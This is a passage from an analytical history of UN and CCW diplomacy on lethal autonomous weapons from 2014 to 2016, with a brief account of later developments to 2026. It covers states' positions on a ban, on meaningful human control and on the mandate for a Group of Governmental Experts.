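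Biontino also chaired the 2016 expert meeting, held from 11 to 15 April. Ninety-four countries attended, 82 of them CCW parties, and 34 outside experts gave presentations. The agenda began with a survey of civilian and military autonomy, followed by working definitions, IHL, a joint session on human rights and ethics, and security. Human rights therefore had a place in the CCW discussions, although the mandate still came from a treaty on armed conflict.

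States generally agreed that LAWS did not yet exist, and France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that said so. They agreed less on what LAWS were, and the view that none existed depended on a fairly narrow idea of them. Switzerland proposed describing them more broadly, as weapons that can carry out tasks governed by IHL "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". Some existing weapons could well fit this description because it includes "partial" replacement. Switzerland thought it premature to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and asked whether the word "lethal" was necessary, since weapons designed not to kill might raise similar problems.

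Biontino opened the meeting by describing a shared view that states should not delegate lethal force to machines "without possibility of human intervention". This is a low standard, given Heyns's warning about supervision in name only. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted meaningful human control over target selection and each attack. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room to decide that a weapon needs little supervision in a particular setting. Pakistan thought that meaningful human control had gained some support as a concept but did not resolve the technological, legal and moral problems.

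The Netherlands took a middle position. It would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but it could not support a moratorium either, and it promised to review its policy in five years.

The dispute over legal reviews was partly about whether the talks should lead to new law. Belgium, France, Israel, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States explained their views on national reviews. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said that existing IHL could deal with the challenges. Zambia answered that reviews were not sufficient and that a ban had to be "on the table". In a briefing paper for the meeting, Article 36 (2016) noted that campaigners and a few states doubted whether better reviews were the best approach to LAWS at that stage.

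A government can begin reviews without waiting for a treaty, but it judges its own weapons. If states disagree about how much human control the law requires, one can approve a weapon that another would reject, and careful reviewing will not remove the disagreement.

On the last day, the experts agreed to recommend that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all interested states. The group would identify the characteristics of LAWS, write a working definition and examine how international law applied. Its subjects would also include ethics, regional security, the risk of an arms race, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and "cyber operations". The experts reconciled the two positions on control with the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which Biontino called a "rapprochement". The phrase is vague enough for either side to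 accept, and it postponed the dispute.

The group's task would be to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". SIPRI later explained that states deliberately left the mandate broad because, after three years of talks, they still had very different views of the problem and what to do about it. Wareham called the recommendations unambitious, and the wording supports her view, since even a completely successful group would only have recommended some options. But the experts added that the CCW's work should not prejudge discussions in other forums, much as Austria and Brazil had wanted in 2013.

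### The Review Conference and the GGE

Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presided over the Fifth Review Conference in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. Pakistan had been the first state to call for a ban, but it could not use the presidency to impose one because the conference worked by consensus.

On the final day the conference established the GGE. It gave the group, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, ten days of meetings in 2017 and asked it to report to that year's meeting of the parties. In April 2016 there had been wide support for about six weeks of meetings over two years. The first session was to take place in April 2017 if the parties met the financial conditions by 1 March, and otherwise in August.

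The parties "welcomed" the three informal meetings but only took note of the chairs' reports, which they said were submitted under the chairs' own responsibility. After three years, governments had formally agreed on a procedure and a list of topics, but not on a common definition or a standard of human control. The GGE was still a step forward, because its formal status created an expectation of results and the CCW had used such groups in its work on landmines, cluster munitions and explosive remnants of war.

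The group first met in November 2017. It concluded that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The CCW's parties adopted the group's guiding principles in 2019. From 2024 the group worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", and by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus at its last session under that mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia had objected to the word "negotiate" and to any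 mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also reported that the talks fell short of a commitment to binding rules. The 128 parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding.

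## How First Committee statements changed from 2014 to 2016

Each October from 2014 to 2016, the First Committee met a few weeks before the CCW's parties decided how to continue the Geneva talks. Delegations therefore spoke largely about what mandate the next talks should have. More of them raised autonomous weapons each year, but most wanted only further discussion.

### The Campaign's counts

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 16 states that raised autonomous weapons in 2013, 23 in 2014, 32 in 2015 and 36 in 2016. The 2013 figure is more reliable than the 35 given on the Campaign's later page, *Outreach at the UN in New York*, because it matches the list of names that the Campaign published at the time. The higher figure would mean that interest fell sharply in 2014 and took two years to recover.

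As in 2013, the counts measure mentions, not support for a ban. In the extracts that the Campaign published, only Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan sought a ban in 2014, and the same was true in 2015, when there were nine more speakers.

Thirteen of the 16 states that spoke in 2013 spoke again in both 2014 and 2015. Costa Rica spoke again in 2015 but not in 2014, and Egypt and Greece did not speak individually in either year. However, Egypt delivered the Arab Group's statement in 2015 and spoke for itself in 2016, and the European Union's statements covered Greece. A count of individual states leaves out participation through group statements.

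There was more turnover among the other speakers. Australia, Bulgaria, Canada and Finland are on the 2014 list in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support at the United Nations in New York* (2014) but not on the 2015 list. Thirteen states, including China, Germany, Israel and Mexico, are on the 2015 list but not the 2014 one. The Campaign's *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015) reports that four of that year's speakers, Botswana, Kuwait, Lebanon and Romania, gave their views for the first time in any forum. They brought the number of states that had spoken publicly since 2013 to 62.

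### Calls for a ban

Pakistan called for a ban in the Human Rights Council in May 2013, but that October it asked the First Committee only for international regulation. On 15 October 2014 it still wanted rules to ensure that states used armed drones and LAWS only in accordance with the UN Charter, human rights law and IHL, which implied that some uses would be lawful. On 22 October, Pakistan said that LAWS were unethical by nature and that introducing them would be illegal. It called for a pre-emptive ban on their further development and use, and for an immediate moratorium by the states developing them.

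The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if introducing the weapons were illegal, there would be no lawful use to regulate. The first repeats wording from Pakistan's 2013 general debate statement, including the phrase about "pre-programmed targets", so the delegation may have reused an old text. Pakistan called for a ban again in both of its 2015 statements.

On 30 October 2015 Pakistan added the argument that states with weapons of mass destruction would be reluctant to give them up if they feared being overwhelmed by LAWS, and that other states would feel encouraged to acquire weapons of mass destruction of their own. The argument is speculative, but it was likely to interest a committee that spends much of its time on nuclear weapons. It also gave governments a reason to care about LAWS even if they never expected to build or face them.

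Cuba had endorsed a moratorium in 2013. In October 2014 it called for a legally binding instrument, under either the UN or the CCW, to prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone used them. It doubted that the weapons could comply with IHL and said that they would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because only developed states could afford them. Pakistan repeated its warning that the technology would spread. The two predictions are compatible if the weapons were expensive at first and became cheaper later.

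India shared some of these worries but did not ask for a ban. It wanted the CCW process to lead to stronger controls that would not widen the technology gap between states or encourage the use of force merely because one side could expect fewer casualties.

On 9 October 2014, Ecuador called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but two weeks later, in the conventional weapons debate, it asked only for serious discussion. In 2015 it said states should consider a ban at the CCW's 2016 Review Conference and refrain from developing the weapons in the meantime.

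Mexico argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could not, in principle, guarantee respect for distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that IHL would therefore already prohibit them. It still concluded that states needed to regulate their development and use. Six months later, at the CCW meeting, Mexico called for a ban.

The vocabulary changed as well. None of the extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014) mentions artificial intelligence. Algeria, Kuwait, Pakistan, Switzerland and the Arab Group used the term between 26 and 30 October 2015, shortly after Costa Rica and the Campaign held a briefing for delegates with Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher. Walsh had helped to draft an open letter that July calling for a ban. The briefing may have influenced some of these statements, but the letter had also brought the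 subject wide publicity.

### Human control

Delegations brought the idea of meaningful human control to New York from the first Geneva meeting. On 16 October 2014 the Netherlands, Switzerland and the UN's disarmament research institute hosted a side event where Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke about the concept. Both governments used the phrase in the First Committee six days later. Switzerland was concerned about weapons that acquire, identify and attack targets without such control. The Netherlands asked what exactly the term meant and announced a multi-year research programme to develop a national view.

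South Africa took up the idea in 2015, saying that there should always be meaningful human control in questions of life and death. It also asked how much oversight "semi-autonomous" weapons would require. The Netherlands had made a similar point in 2014, that many of the questions about LAWS also applied to autonomous functions in weapons generally.

Israel said in 2015 that states needed to define both "autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control". Costa Rica also asked for a definition, but used the term "significant human control". The two countries wanted different things from the talks, with Costa Rica asking for an expert group to recommend next steps and Israel saying only that states should explore the subject further. A state could therefore ask for a definition either as a step towards rules or as a reason to wait.

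Other states expressed the idea differently. Sweden said that humans should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The Nordic countries jointly said that humans should always bear "the ultimate responsibility" for such decisions. This is a weaker requirement, because a commander could accept responsibility for launching a weapon that then chose its own targets. In October 2015, Switzerland used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which the Geneva experts settled on as a compromise in April 2016.

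The ICRC focused on what it called a weapon's critical functions: searching for, identifying, selecting and attacking targets. On 14 October 2014 it told the committee that some weapons already in use had growing autonomy in these functions. It seriously doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in very narrow scenarios and simple environments. The United Nations based its "killer robots" headline that day on the ICRC's statement. A year later the ICRC asked states to begin setting limits on autonomy in the critical functions, which they could do without first agreeing on which weapons to call LAWS.

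### Requests for a stronger mandate

In October 2014 the states that discussed the CCW generally wanted it to hold another round of talks. France said it would argue for a renewed mandate, and the Netherlands and Switzerland also supported one. On 28 October the Campaign went further, asking for a GGE and substantially more than four days of meetings. It also complained that the panels of experts in Geneva had been all male.

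Austria, the Netherlands and Costa Rica took up the request for a GGE the following year, and the Dutch and Costa Rican delegations wanted the group to produce recommendations in time for the 2016 Review Conference. Ireland proposed an open-ended working group. Croatia, New Zealand and Switzerland asked for a stronger mandate without specifying a GGE, and Croatia said states would eventually have to take some decisions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) told the committee that the CCW process was "aiming too low and going too slow". In November the parties agreed only to a third informal meeting.

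The United States supported more expert discussion but said in 2014 that it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead". It wanted the experts to cover the policy, technical, legal and operational challenges of autonomy, as well as the "comprehensive review of weapon systems". That emphasis is consistent with preferring to improve its own reviews rather than accept a new prohibition. In 2015 the United States asked for a "robust" programme of work for the following year, again without saying what it should achieve.

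The United Kingdom said even less. In both years it thanked the chair of the expert meeting, said the issue was well within the CCW's remit, and supported continuing "in this vein" the next year.

### Group statements

Several groups of states also made joint statements, which represented many governments that did not speak about the weapons on their own. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, said in 2014 and 2015 that LAWS raised ethical, legal, moral, technical and security questions. It wanted states to examine these questions in light of IHL and human rights law. Only the members that had joined the CCW welcomed its expert meetings and supported further talks there.

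The movement did not ask for a ban. Its joint text had to suit Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan, which wanted one, as well as India, which preferred continued discussion. Speaking for the Campaign in October 2016, Hunt (2016), in *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, cited the movement's appeal for the questions to be "thoroughly deliberated and examined" in support of a pre-emptive ban, but a government opposed to a ban could have endorsed the same words.

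In 2014 and 2015, the African Group, represented by Nigeria, used almost the same words to call autonomous weapons a "lingering question" and to say that manufacturing them would cross a threshold that raised legal and moral issues. In 2014 it also commended the CCW's work and urged governments to stay engaged.

The Arab Group asked for more than the other groups did. In the statement that Egypt delivered on 26 October 2015, it asked states to restrict the development, use and stockpiling of the weapons, though it did not ask for an outright ban. This request resembles Egypt's own demand in 2013 for regulation before deployment.

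The European Union praised the CCW as a unique forum for diplomatic, legal and military expertise and said that the expert meetings were helping to build a common understanding. It did not take a position on a ban. Its members had different priorities. In 2015, Austria asked for a GGE, while the United Kingdom, then still a member, was content with more expert meetings.

### The 2016 session

Governments met in October 2016 knowing that the Geneva experts had recommended a GGE and that the Review Conference would decide on it in December. At least 15 states mentioned autonomous weapons on 21 October alone, according to the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 17th meeting* (2016). Finland, France, Ireland, Italy and Switzerland supported setting up the group, and Switzerland wanted it to have a strong mandate. Croatia called meaningful human control "of pivotal importance".

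The press summary of the same meeting, the United Nations' *With Armed Robots, Drones, New Weapons on Horizon, States Must Fill Gaps*, leaves out eight of the 15 passages, including those from Austria and Italy. The summaries for the other days of the debate may be just as incomplete.

Austria largely repeated its 2015 text, but no longer described the weapons as something that might seem a distant threat, and now said that states risked crossing a dangerous threshold "soon". Egypt wanted rules for the military use of artificial intelligence and said that existing disarmament law had gaps. New Zealand supported the CCW in principle, but warned against letting arguments over procedure limit progress. It also recalled that going outside the CCW to protect civilians had brought "nothing but positive results", which the other delegations would have recognised as a reference to the treaties on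 landmines and cluster munitions. New Zealand did not threaten to go outside the CCW over autonomous weapons.

Iran objected to the forum for the talks. Without naming autonomous weapons, it said that talks on the military uses of new technologies needed a General Assembly mandate and should be open to all states on equal terms, not only to the parties to "a certain convention", presumably the CCW, which Iran had not joined. It also insisted on consensus, so any state could still have blocked a decision in the larger forum.

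China first appeared on the Campaign's list in 2015, when it expressed concern about LAWS and said international law should apply. On 21 October 2016 it supported "continued and in-depth discussions" so that countries could gradually reach a consensus. It did not say whether it wanted a GGE or what the consensus should be.

Russia was the most openly doubtful. The United Nations press summary for 20 October, *Spotlighting Human Costs of Wide-spread Arms Transfers*, reports that Russia had "major concerns" about a GGE on LAWS. Russia said the results of the informal talks were not encouraging, though it was prepared to discuss the matter further. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose coordinator had gone to Moscow in September to argue for the group, Russia gave way in December and let the Review Conference set it up. A year later Russia told the First Committee that the topic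 was premature and opposed any attempt to impose preventive limits or prohibitions, although in May 2013 it had warned that these weapons could undermine the international legal order.

Costa Rica, by contrast, moved toward a ban. It had asked states to consider national moratoria in 2013 and had asked for a GGE in 2015. On 20 October 2016 it called for an open working group to draft a convention prohibiting the weapons. This was the most specific treaty proposal in that year's debate on conventional weapons. Four days later, Ecuador wanted the Review Conference to consider the humanitarian and ethical concerns with a view to a possible ban, according to the United Nations' *Calling for Norms to Stymie Cyberattacks*. Pakistan repeated that the weapons were unethical by nature and added that terrorists might obtain them.

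Most new support for a ban came in Geneva. The number of states calling for one rose from nine to 19 during 2016, with five joining at the CCW's April meeting, including Costa Rica, and five more at the Review Conference. Argentina, Guatemala and Venezuela all spoke in the First Committee on 21 October without requesting a ban, but endorsed one in December. Of the three, Venezuela came closest to requesting one in October, when it condemned drone killings and warned that robots could soon follow the same path. The First Committee debates therefore do not reliably show how many governments supported a ban.

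### From statements to resolutions

None of these statements led to a decision in New York about autonomous weapons. The only related text before the committee was its annual resolution on the CCW, which expressed general support for the convention. The state that had chaired the CCW's last annual meeting introduced it, as Poland did in 2015, and the committee customarily adopted it by consensus. Delegations could therefore support the resolution whatever they thought of a ban. The CCW's parties still had to settle the mandate for talks themselves.

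The committee adopted its first resolution devoted to autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Austria led the drafting, and Russia and India voted against the resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York in 2025. All UN members could attend, including those outside the CCW, as Iran had wanted in 2016. But Iran had also insisted on consensus, and the Assembly approved the consultations by majority vote.
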